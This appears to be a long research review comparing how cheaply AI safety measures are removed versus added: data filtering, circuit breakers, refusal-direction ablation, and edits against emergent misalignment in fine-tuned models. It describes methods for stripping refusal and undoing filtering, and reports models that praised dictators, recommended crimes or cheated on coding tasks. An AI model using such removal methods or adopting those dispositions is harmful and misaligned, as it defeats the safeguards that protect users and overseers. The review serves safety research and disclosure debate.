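Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of a protein's sequence, on data without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced the gains from scale only for viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations rose by 0.196 for viral proteins without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 either way. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences, which are public and free, restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

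### Tests on other language models

Several groups have repeated the experiment on language models, filtering out different topics. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities.

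*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It compared removing whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, with hiding only the medical tokens inside each document. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and about 1/7,000 to match the token-filtered one. Both gaps widened as the models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

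The amount of fine-tuning needed to close the gap varies far more. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from the Wikipedia text used to train a 254-million-parameter model. An attacker then needed 85 to 92 million tokens to bring the model's loss on biology back to that of an unfiltered model. The attacker needed only 13 million after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal states on the subject. In Rathi and Radford's results at 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to reverse as RMU, while hiding medical tokens took 13 times as many.

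The least encouraging figure comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. After that, 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to lower the model's loss on such papers to the unfiltered model's level. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 3,000 times as many tokens.

Much of this difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages and had not been fine-tuned on medical papers, so the filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. In Shilov and colleagues' test, the unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's own biology articles, so learning the style helped the attacker less. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with factual questions, which a model can't answer by imitating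 a style. The 100,000-token figure is a reason for caution about filters judged by loss alone, but it doesn't show that an attacker could restore the facts as quickly.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make the missing subject harder to learn. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The model's loss on general text hardly changed, but its loss on biology questions rose somewhat more than with filtering alone.

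Training a model on false information doesn't always help. *Deep Ignorance* mixed documents containing deliberately false biology into the last stage of training and found no convincing improvement over filtering. The documents often raised the models' scores on the restricted subject, perhaps because they drew attention to it. Russinovich's false answers worked better, but he trained the model to give them only after ablation and checked that each one contained a critical error.

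These tests don't show how well filtering would hold up in a much larger model. The gap before an attack widens with size in both language and protein models, but the amount of training needed to close it doesn't change with size in a consistent way. It rose with size for the protein models. With Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, it fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at about 1 billion. The largest filtered language model in these attacks had 6.9 billion parameters, and its makers stopped training it while it was still much less capable than other models that size.

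### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone includes the fact in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts.

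Circuit breakers fail in different situations than filtering does, because they disrupt the processing of harmful material wherever it comes from. Models with circuit breakers often could not answer even when the abstract contained the answer, so adding circuit breakers to a filtered model compensated for that model's weakness. The combination also improved resistance to two other attacks, one that put 16 worked examples in the prompt and one that altered activations. On most other tests, it did about as well as the better of the two methods alone.

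The combination failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. No model in the experiment resisted this attack, whatever its defenses. Fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breakers, as it had in the other tests, and the abstract then provided the information the model still lacked.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds. A model that only repeats the answer from a passage provides little benefit, because someone who has found the passage can read it themselves. A more capable model might combine many documents or explain how to apply them. Short questions about single abstracts don't test those abilities. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, has written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold up as models become more capable,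 and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

The same weakness can be useful for a hosted model, because the provider could train one filtered model and give it access to a restricted database only when it serves trusted users.

### Facts, skills and dispositions

Filtering also depends on recognizing the text to remove. Shilov and colleagues note that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents in its tests, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A developer can reduce these false alarms, but the filter will then miss more dangerous text. Roland and colleagues tested a severe version of this problem by leaving half the training data unlabeled and treating it as safe. The filtered model then predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training.

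They reduced that figure to 60% with a method called GRAM, which steers what the model learns from restricted text into separate modules that the developer can delete before release. Once a module begins to specialize, much of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text seems to collect there too. When the labels were complete, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. Its modules also let developers produce several versions of a model for different users from one training run.

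No labeling method helps when the same material is both dangerous and useful. For example, the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. Anthropic warns in its account of GRAM that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. General skills such as programming or planning are even harder to separate, because a model learns them from text on almost every subject.

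Filtering can also make it harder to add selective refusal later. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions. But the model trained with medical tokens hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. It apparently learned to refuse what was unfamiliar, which worked for medicine as a whole but would not let a developer permit one branch and forbid another.

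The evidence for filtering is weaker for dispositions, such as a tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests. Two earlier projects removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* tested models from one of these projects and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. It suggests that developers can withhold a technical fact because it is precise and appears in few documents, whereas a disposition requires no precise knowledge. For example, a model trained without insults still learns the words needed to write one.

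## Editing out a harmful disposition

In most of the cases so far, a developer tried to make a safeguard last and an attacker tried to remove it. The roles reverse when a model has picked up a harmful disposition that the developer wants to remove. If removal takes little effort whatever the behavior, the developer should now have the easier job.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have studied this situation most closely in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions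 and 6% on a set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Others later produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

In most of these studies, a judge model rates each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from counting as misaligned, but it also means that an edit can lower the misalignment rate by making the model's replies incoherent.

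One explanation of the effect is that the bad examples strengthen a persona, a representation of what kind of character is speaking, which the model uses on every subject. Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the reply was identical, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four unrelated subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which together span a subspace. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones.

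Adding the leading direction to the untouched model's activations alone made it misaligned. The misalignment rate rose from 0% to 45.4% as the added vector was scaled up, while at least 98% of replies stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Instilling the disposition was therefore as simple as inducing refusal.

### Removing it after training

Removing it was harder. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. Nadaf's main edit replaces an activation h with

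h′ = h − QQᵀh

which is directional ablation extended from one direction to as many as four. Nadaf applied it at three layers to a published misaligned model while the model generated its replies. The share of misaligned replies fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, whereas ablating a random subspace left it at 28.2%. The edit thus removed about a third of the misalignment, though the uncertainty is wide, from 17% to 52%.

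Nadaf also tried three permanent edits to the weights. To judge them, Nadaf compared how probable the model found two prepared answers to the same question, one misaligned and one aligned:

margin = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer)

The first edit tested whether a harmful disposition can be separated from the ability to portray a bad character, for example when quoting a villain. Nadaf took a direction for being a misaligned assistant, subtracted the part it shared with that ability, and ablated the rest from the weights. The margin for misalignment fell by 0.23 and the margin for portraying villains fell by 0.46, so the edit did not affect the disposition alone.

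The second edit deleted the persona-subspace part of the weight changes that had made three published models misaligned. That part was only about 0.3% of the change, and deleting it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of the three models.

In the third edit, Nadaf stopped six weight matrices from writing into the subspace and then added the persona direction from outside. The margin began to rise at the same strength as in an unedited model. When Nadaf measured the persona direction again in the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

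Nadaf concludes that editing the weights after training is not a defense in any form tried. The evidence is weaker than three failures would suggest. Nadaf did not test any of the three edits by having the edited models write answers. The first and third edits also changed a model that nobody had made misaligned, and they changed only six matrices, whereas a 48-layer model has 96 that write to the residual stream. Abliteration of refusal changes all of them. The layers Nadaf left unedited could keep writing the persona, which would explain why it remained.

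Even a successful removal could fail the test of the third edit, because the edited matrices can't block a vector that is added from outside and doesn't pass through them. An abliterated model would probably fail too, since adding the refusal direction back should make it refuse again, yet attackers have good reason to count abliteration as a success.

### One shared direction or many

An earlier experiment made removal look much easier. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-of-means direction from a model's misaligned and aligned replies. They reported that models fine-tuned on different datasets gave nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Ablating a direction taken from one misaligned model was also effective at reducing misalignment in others.

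The training data explain part of the difference from Nadaf's result, but the base model does not, because both experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the datasets behind the shared direction all consisted of advice. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

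*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also found that ablating a direction from insecure code did not remove misalignment that came from medical advice. The table compares the ablations.

| Misaligned model | What the researchers ablated | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, medical advice (Li and colleagues) | The model's own direction | 4.5% → 1.3% |
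| Same model | Direction from insecure code | 4.5% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt) | The model's own direction, in one group of layers | 21.4% → 9.8% |
| Same model | The model's own direction, in all layers | 21.4% → 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (Nadaf) | Subspace from the untouched model, in three layers | 27.9% → 17.7% |

The choice of edit seems to matter most. Ablation removed more misalignment when researchers measured the direction on the misaligned model itself, and still more when they ablated it in every layer. Nadaf did neither, so the low figure may be due more to the edit than to the disposition. However, ablating the direction in every layer made Drake and Eberstadt's model less coherent. Incoherent replies never count as misaligned, so some of the fall to 3.1% may be due to incoherence rather than better alignment.

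The absolute rates are hard to compare because they were measured differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such rates depend on the few questions used, the judge and the thresholds, and can conflate misalignment with lost capability. Li and colleagues' judge had a correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. These problems matter less for comparisons within a row of the table, because the questions and the judge are the same before and after the edit.

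How similarity is measured also affects how alike the directions appear. Activations in a language model tend to vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated vectors look similar. Drake and Eberstadt found that correcting for this reduced the similarity between the financial-advice and sports-advice directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest corrected similarity among their four datasets was 0.27, between code and medical advice. The models may still share some mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads most responsible for the misalignment direction are in the same places in every fine-tuned model, though heads in the same place need not have the same function.

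Li and colleagues doubt that a general evil persona is involved. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the training examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern consistently. If the disposition depends this much on the training data, a developer may have to find a new direction for each misaligned model.

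### Editing during training

Developers can also intervene while a model is learning from bad examples. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and projected the persona subspace out of its activations throughout training. Nadaf turned the projection off before testing the model, so any benefit had to come from the weights. The share of misaligned replies was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% when Nadaf projected out a random subspace instead. A second pass through the data raised this share only to 0.02%.

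The random subspace is an imperfect control because it carries less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace does. Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, but this had no effect, and 26.6% of replies were still misaligned.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a different edit in their work on persona vectors. They find the vector for a trait, such as sycophancy, by comparing a model's activations when it is instructed to show the trait with its activations when it is instructed to show the opposite. One way to suppress the trait is to subtract the vector whenever the model runs. Another, called preventative steering, is to add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

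Adding an unwanted trait during training can help keep a model from learning it, as a small example shows. Suppose the bad examples reward activations with a trait component of 3, and the original model's component is 0. Training changes the weights only enough to bring the total, including anything added from outside, to 3.

| Edit during training | Component the weights learn | Component once the edit is off |
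|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Add 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Project the component out | 0 | 0 |

Adding the vector during training supplies part of the change that the weights would otherwise have to learn, while subtracting it increases the change they have to learn. Projection holds the component along the vector at 0 regardless of the weights, so training provides no signal to change it.

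Drake and Eberstadt observed the effect of subtraction in a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Steering away from the persona during training, which seems the obvious edit, roughly doubled the share of misaligned replies, from 24.2% to 49.7% averaged over three runs. Steering along random directions lowered it to between 15.5% and 19.4%.

The example assumes that the trait can pass through only one direction, but real models can use others. Nadaf reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues also tried penalizing the trait direction during training, but the model learned to represent the trait along different ones. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalized a selected set of sparse autoencoder features linked to misalignment, and the misalignment came back during a second pass through the data.

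### What each edit costs

Nadaf's projection prevented the narrow behavior along with the broad one. The model gave reckless financial advice in 90.2% of replies on that subject after ordinary fine-tuning, and in none after fine-tuning with the projection. This raises the possibility that the model had lost the ability to take on any character, which a novelist or a safety tester might need. Nadaf's test cannot show whether it had, because it used the same alignment ratings as the main result, and anything that raised those ratings would also have made the narrow behavior seem to disappear. Nadaf did not test the model's general abilities either.

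A milder intervention gives some reason for concern. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions shared by misaligned models' updates. The share of misaligned replies fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%, but the model's margin for portraying a bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50.

Chen and Arditi recommend using persona vectors for preventative steering rather than subtracting them at run time, because preventative steering preserves MMLU accuracy. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using vectors for sycophancy and hallucination.

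| | Subtracting at run time | Adding during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Original chat models | Models fine-tuned to show the trait |
| Trait score before the edit | 4% to 34% | 89% to 100% |
| Trait score at full strength | Below 6% | 28% to 95% |
| Coherence | Above 89%, except 40% in one case | Roughly unchanged |
| MMLU | Not measured | Varied by at most 2.1 points |

The two columns measure different tasks. Run-time subtraction looks more thorough, but it started from models that hardly showed the traits. The missing MMLU scores also prevent a direct comparison of utility. Preventative steering kept the models capable and coherent, but it often left most of the trait in place.

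Steering also changed how the models handled harmful requests. Steering against hallucination lowered attack success on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B, and by 39 and 85 percentage points in the other two models. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data appeared to have weakened refusal, and much of the drop probably came from reversing that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that differed between benchmarks, and in Llama 3.1 8B it raised attack success from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

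### When removal is cheap

Nadaf also ablated the persona subspace in a model that a single steering direction had made misaligned. None of its 2,800 replies were misaligned afterwards, as the algebra of ablation predicts if the direction lies within the subspace. The same type of edit removed only about a third of the misalignment produced by fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning also caused misalignment through other pathways, or that editing three layers was not enough to block the main one.

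A developer also has to find the direction. Almost any harmful request makes a chat model refuse, so an attacker can collect as many refusals as necessary. But a misaligned model may misbehave in only a few percent of its replies. Drake and Eberstadt estimated each direction from between 38 and 177 misaligned replies, and one of their models produced too few to estimate any direction.

A direction that predicts a behavior may not control it. The LessWrong post *Emotion steering moves cheat* offers weak evidence for this from one 2-billion-parameter model. Adding or subtracting an emotion vector moved the rate of cheating on a coding task between 4% and 44%, while suppressing a direction trained to predict cheating did almost nothing. But subtracting another steering vector did reduce cheating, so the effect seems to depend on how the author found the direction rather than on whether it was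 added or removed. Two judge models agreed only moderately about which replies were cheating, and LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models.

Retraining doesn't require searching for a direction. Drake and Eberstadt note that Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned model with a small amount of corrective fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning removes safeguards in much the same way, so whoever retrains the model last may have the advantage, whether they are removing a good disposition or a bad one.

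Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence against the idea that removing a behavior is inherently easy. One vector made an untouched model more misaligned than fine-tuning had, while the edits meant to remove the disposition either left much of it in place or had side effects. The edit most similar to refusal ablation, which used the model's own direction in every layer, removed most of the disposition but reduced coherence, whereas removing refusal from the older chat models barely affected theirs. Removal seems to be easy when a behavior depends on a narrow representation that is simple to find and that the model can do without. Refusal in those models fits that description well, while a disposition learned from bad examples fits it only partly.

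## Comparing the costs across the cases

The table compares the seven cases. Costs marked with a dagger (†) are given in training steps or rounds. They cannot be compared between rows because a step or round has no fixed value in dollars or computing time.

| Case | Cost of weakening safety | Cost of adding or restoring safety | Utility lost | Who ran the test | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
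| Refusal direction: removing refusal, or inducing it on every request | Under $5 of computing for a 70B model; no harmful answers needed | Not reported; inducing refusal uses the same vector | Removal: under 1% on average on all tests but one. Inducing refusal: harmless requests go unanswered | Arditi and colleagues, who devised the method | Refusing everything |
| Rank-One Safety Injection: strengthening refusal | One ablation, according to the algebra; computing time not reported | 50 pairs of requests, no training | At most 0.6 MMLU points; up to 7.2 points fewer harmless requests answered | Abu Shairah and colleagues, the developers | Selective refusal, persistence |
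| Circuit breakers: disrupting harmful output | Not reported for the embedding attack that always succeeded | 20 minutes on one data-center GPU, plus harmful answers to train on | About 0.5 points on general benchmarks; 4 points more chat requests refused (Llama-3 8B) | The developers; Schwinn and Geisler and others re-tested | Selective refusal, persistence |
| INSEP: making refusal survive ablation | 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on a 1B model† | 150 training steps†; computing time not reported | MMLU changed by −3.8 to +1.9 points; Phi-4 refused about 22% of suspicious-sounding harmless requests | Brugere and colleagues, the developers | Persistence |
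| TAR: making hidden knowledge survive fine-tuning | About 66 fine-tuning steps at the fastest setting in one re-test† | 750 rounds of simulated attacks on eight data-center GPUs†; total time not reported | 7.5 to 12.6 points on unrelated MMLU subjects | The developers; three other groups re-tested | Persistence |
| Data filtering: keeping dangerous knowledge out | Under $100 of computing by one estimate, plus data that might cost tens of thousands of dollars | 0.61% more computing, spent before pretraining | At most 1.7 MMLU points | The developers; other groups tried filtering on other models | Persistence |
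| Emergent misalignment: removing a harmful disposition | Adding one vector, or fine-tuning on narrow bad examples; computing time not reported | Not reported; ablation afterwards removed about a third | Projection during training also abolished the narrow trained behavior; general abilities not measured | Nadaf; other groups ran related tests | Reversed case |

Even the dollar figures cover different things. The $5 covers a finished edit, but the $100 excludes the work of choosing what to train on. The reported cost of an attack is the lowest that testers have found so far, so further testing can lower it but not raise it. Circuit breakers and TAR both looked weaker after outsiders attacked them, but the figures for INSEP come only from its developers.

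There are at least five possible explanations for the attacker's advantage, and only some of them concern representation editing.

### What refusal leaves intact

Safety training usually leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes refusal doesn't have to teach the model anything. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability lies behind refusal in Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They removed refusal by fine-tuning each model on 51 harmful requests with answers and, in all but the largest, by ablation. Their estimate of a model's effective dangerous capability is

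accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP's biosecurity questions that the model gets right. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the researchers read the answer from the model's probabilities, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. Compliance is the share of open-ended requests about biological weapons that the model answers. Accuracy is multiplied by compliance, and the safety gap is the difference between this product with and without safeguards.

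Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. If removal raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and largest models, the safety gap would be 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.50 for the smallest and 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77 for the largest. Tests of only the original models would miss this growth, because refusals kept compliance times accuracy below 0.05 for every original model except one with 70 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 family showed the same trend.

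The product may understate how fast the danger grows. The smallest model's 55% may reflect little knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing doubles, from 30 points to 60. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could also overestimate the danger, because a model that passes a multiple-choice test may still be unable to write instructions that work. They studied only two model families, neither of which had tamper-resistant safeguards.

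Data filtering supports the explanation from the other side, because an attacker who faces missing knowledge has to supply it.

But intact knowledge explains why removing refusal is worthwhile, not why it is cheap. In the password-lock experiment, rerouting left the model's ability in place, yet a fixed edit to the activations recovered none of it. The low cost of ablation seems to depend on how narrowly a model represents refusal, and developers may have some control over that. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces the narrow representation partly to safety datasets in which many refusals open with the same words. Training on these repeated openings changes the activations along only a few directions. The paper measures the spread by stable rank. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of a set of activations along perpendicular directions, the stable rank is

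(s₁² + s₂² + …) / (largest s)²

A set with strengths of 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02, so it is close to one-dimensional, while strengths of 10, 10 and 10 give a stable rank of 3. More varied openings in the training examples can raise the stable rank and make ablation less effective, so part of the attacker's advantage may come from how developers happen to write those examples.

This explanation also applies to methods other than representation editing. Refusal leaves the model's knowledge intact, so someone can also reach it by fine-tuning the model or, without access to the weights, by jailbreaking a hosted one.

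### Blanket removal and selective refusal

An edit that applies equally to every request suits an attacker, who wants the model never to refuse, better than a developer, who wants it to refuse only some requests. This explanation is about representation editing itself, and it would apply even if the developer and the attacker had the same access to the model.

Experiments on the refusal direction provide the clearest support. Arditi and colleagues induced blanket refusal with a single vector, but steering along any of the 11 directions studied by Joad and colleagues did not make models more selective about what they refused.

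*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* compared edits of matched size and found that the best tool for removing refusal was not the best one for injecting it. This doesn't show that removal is easier overall, since each goal had a tool that worked.

Conditional steering and Rank-One Safety Injection also achieved selectivity with little compute. Both methods are weak on persistence, because an attacker can ablate or switch off what they add.

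Removing a behavior is also difficult when the removal has to be selective, as Goyal and Daumé found with mistaken refusals and Nadaf found with a misaligned disposition. Representation editing therefore seems to work better for blanket changes than for selective ones, whether the goal is to remove a behavior or add one.

### Moving last

Attackers can study an open-weight model's defense after release. In Brugere and colleagues' threat model, the developer trains the defense once and never sees the attacker's example requests, while the attacker has unlimited computing time. Attackers have this advantage because they have the weights, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still respond.

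Ablation cancels Rank-One Safety Injection for this reason. An attacker can also switch to a kind of attack the developer didn't prepare for. In Brugere and colleagues' test of seven defenses on a 1-billion-parameter model, all seven had harm scores within 0.07 of the undefended model's after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and four scored worse than the undefended model.

Making the last change to a misaligned model does not always correct it, however. Nadaf edited models after the harmful training, and most of the disposition remained. A trigger-like prompt also raised one edited model's preference for misaligned answers above the level that Nadaf took as a sign that the disposition had returned. Nadaf tested this at only one strength, but the result suggests that the edit had suppressed the disposition without removing it.

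Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, had more success. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that misalignment training amplifies or suppresses in four open-weight models. Steering single features returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment and made aligned models give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time. Their result and Nadaf's are compatible if whoever edits a model last prevails only by finding an edit that reaches the representation behind the behavior.

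Developers can also benefit from acting early, by filtering data or by editing activations during training as Nadaf did. An attacker who has only the finished weights cannot change those choices without further training.

### Usefulness on both sides

A developer has to keep a model useful for everyone who downloads it, whereas an attacker may need only one kind of harmful answer. TAR and latent adversarial training both had trouble keeping models broadly useful.

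But an attacker also needs a model that works. Dombrowski and colleagues used another language model to grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning to remove the safeguards typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. This damage barely showed in the multiple-choice scores.

Ablation often avoids this loss. It left the quality of the trivia answers almost unchanged. Reasoning models lose more, so the advantage may not carry over fully to newer systems. An attacker can also tolerate some loss by using the original model for ordinary work and the edited copy only when the original refuses.

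Developers, too, can avoid large losses of utility, as they mostly did with INSEP and data filtering. The need to preserve utility rules out some defenses, but it does not explain well why attackers defeat the rest. This need applies to retraining as much as to representation editing. Having the weights matters mainly because it lets an attacker keep both versions of the model.

### Many attempts, one success

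If five independent attacks each had a 10% chance of defeating a defense, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Real attacks often exploit the same weakness, so they are not independent. Still, a defense that resists one attack can fail against another, as latent adversarial training did. In Brugere and colleagues' test, no single attack was the strongest against every defense, so a developer who tested defenses against only one attack would choose partly by luck.

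The automated search for the best ablation took 4 to 21 times as long as ordinary ablation, but an attacker has to run it successfully only once to get a permanently altered model. Possession of the weights again matters most, because it lets the attacker make repeated attempts unobserved, whereas a company that hosts a model can limit attempts and block accounts.

The attacker must also be able to tell whether an attack has worked. Russinovich's defense exploits this by giving false answers that make a failed attack look successful. Developers could therefore gain more by making success hard to verify than by blocking one more kind of attack.

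In the reversed case, the side removing the behavior has the harder task. A developer who wants to eliminate a harmful disposition needs the edit to hold for every prompt, and it fails if even one trigger brings the disposition back. An attacker removing refusal can just ask again if the model occasionally refuses. Removal looks easier in the refusal cases partly because researchers hold it to a much lower standard of success.

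### What closing the gap would mean

Making removal impossible is the most demanding goal, and it cannot be achieved while people can freely retrain the weights. Brugere and colleagues describe INSEP as "not an impossibility result against every attacker".

A weaker goal is to make removing a safeguard cost nearly as much as training a comparable model without it. Further protection would add little, because an attacker could train that model instead. Current evidence is far from showing that this goal has been met, because even the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used a tiny fraction of the tokens used in pretraining.

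The practical limit may be lower still, because attackers can choose among models. Suppose one model costs $100,000 to unlock and an equally capable one costs $5. An attacker who needs only that level of ability will pay $5. A developer's defense is therefore most valuable when its model is much more capable than the alternatives, or when developers of similar models protect theirs too.

A third standard is that removing a safeguard must be too difficult or expensive for most attackers. This is easier to meet and could prevent a good deal of casual misuse, provided that developers specify the attacker's budget, data and skill. But it may not be enough for an open-weight model. If a million people downloaded the model and only one in 1,000 could remove the safeguard, about 1,000 people could do it, and any one of them could publish the altered weights for everyone else.

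A model's size provides some protection against the removal of its safeguards. With eight data-center GPUs, Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their standard tools to remove safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned a compressed version instead but could not ablate it. That obstacle would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group, and it would not protect a smaller model with the same dangerous knowledge.

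Making attack and defense equally demanding would not close the gap under any of these standards. A defense that took 20 minutes to add and 20 minutes to remove would give the model almost no protection. A developer can reasonably use far more resources than an attacker would save, because one round of training protects every copy. The useful comparison is between the total resources an attack requires, including data and expertise, and the value of what it provides.

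### Symmetry and publication

The symmetry claim is correct about the available operations, but equal access to them doesn't give attackers and developers equal benefits.

This affects the case for publishing research. A new way to find a refusal direction can help developers strengthen refusal, as it helped Abu Shairah and colleagues, and can give developers an attack to train against. But developers can use it only on models they haven't released or copies they still control, while attackers can immediately use it on every model they have already downloaded.

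Arditi and colleagues justified publishing ablation in 2024 partly by pointing out that people already knew fine-tuning could remove safeguards from open-weight models. They acknowledged that ablation made removal slightly easier, but did not think it substantially changed the risk of releasing such models. They also expected that risk to grow as models became more capable, and argued that policymakers and researchers needed to understand how fragile the safeguards were before that happened.

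Brugere and colleagues published a defense and tested only attacks that others had already described. They were mainly concerned that an attacker could use their results to find targets with weak defenses. They judged that withholding the results would do more harm, because people would continue to rely on those defenses. They released no defended or attacked models and no expanded sets of harmful requests.

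These admissions can also support the case against publication. Ablation spared attackers the work of collecting harmful answers. Others then built tools to automate the procedure, and Brugere and colleagues report that people have made more than 5,000 models with one of them. Each publication may add little to what attackers already know, but researchers can then cite that knowledge to argue that the next publication adds little too. The low risk from models in 2024 is also a weak justification for releasing a method that works on later models.

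Secrecy might not have prevented this for long, because the method is simple enough that others could plausibly have discovered it. Without public evidence, developers might also have kept releasing models in the belief that refusal protected them. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public indication that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with safeguards removed.

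The case for disclosure is strongest when a defense has failed. A developer who wrongly trusts a safeguard may release weights that nobody can take back, while an attacker who learns of the failure may save only the time needed to test the safeguard. Releasing ready-made removal tools is harder to justify, because they help people who could not have implemented a published method. Dombrowski and colleagues nevertheless released their removal code so that developers could measure the safety gap. They also published their dangerous questions, which others can use to test compliance, but withheld the answers.
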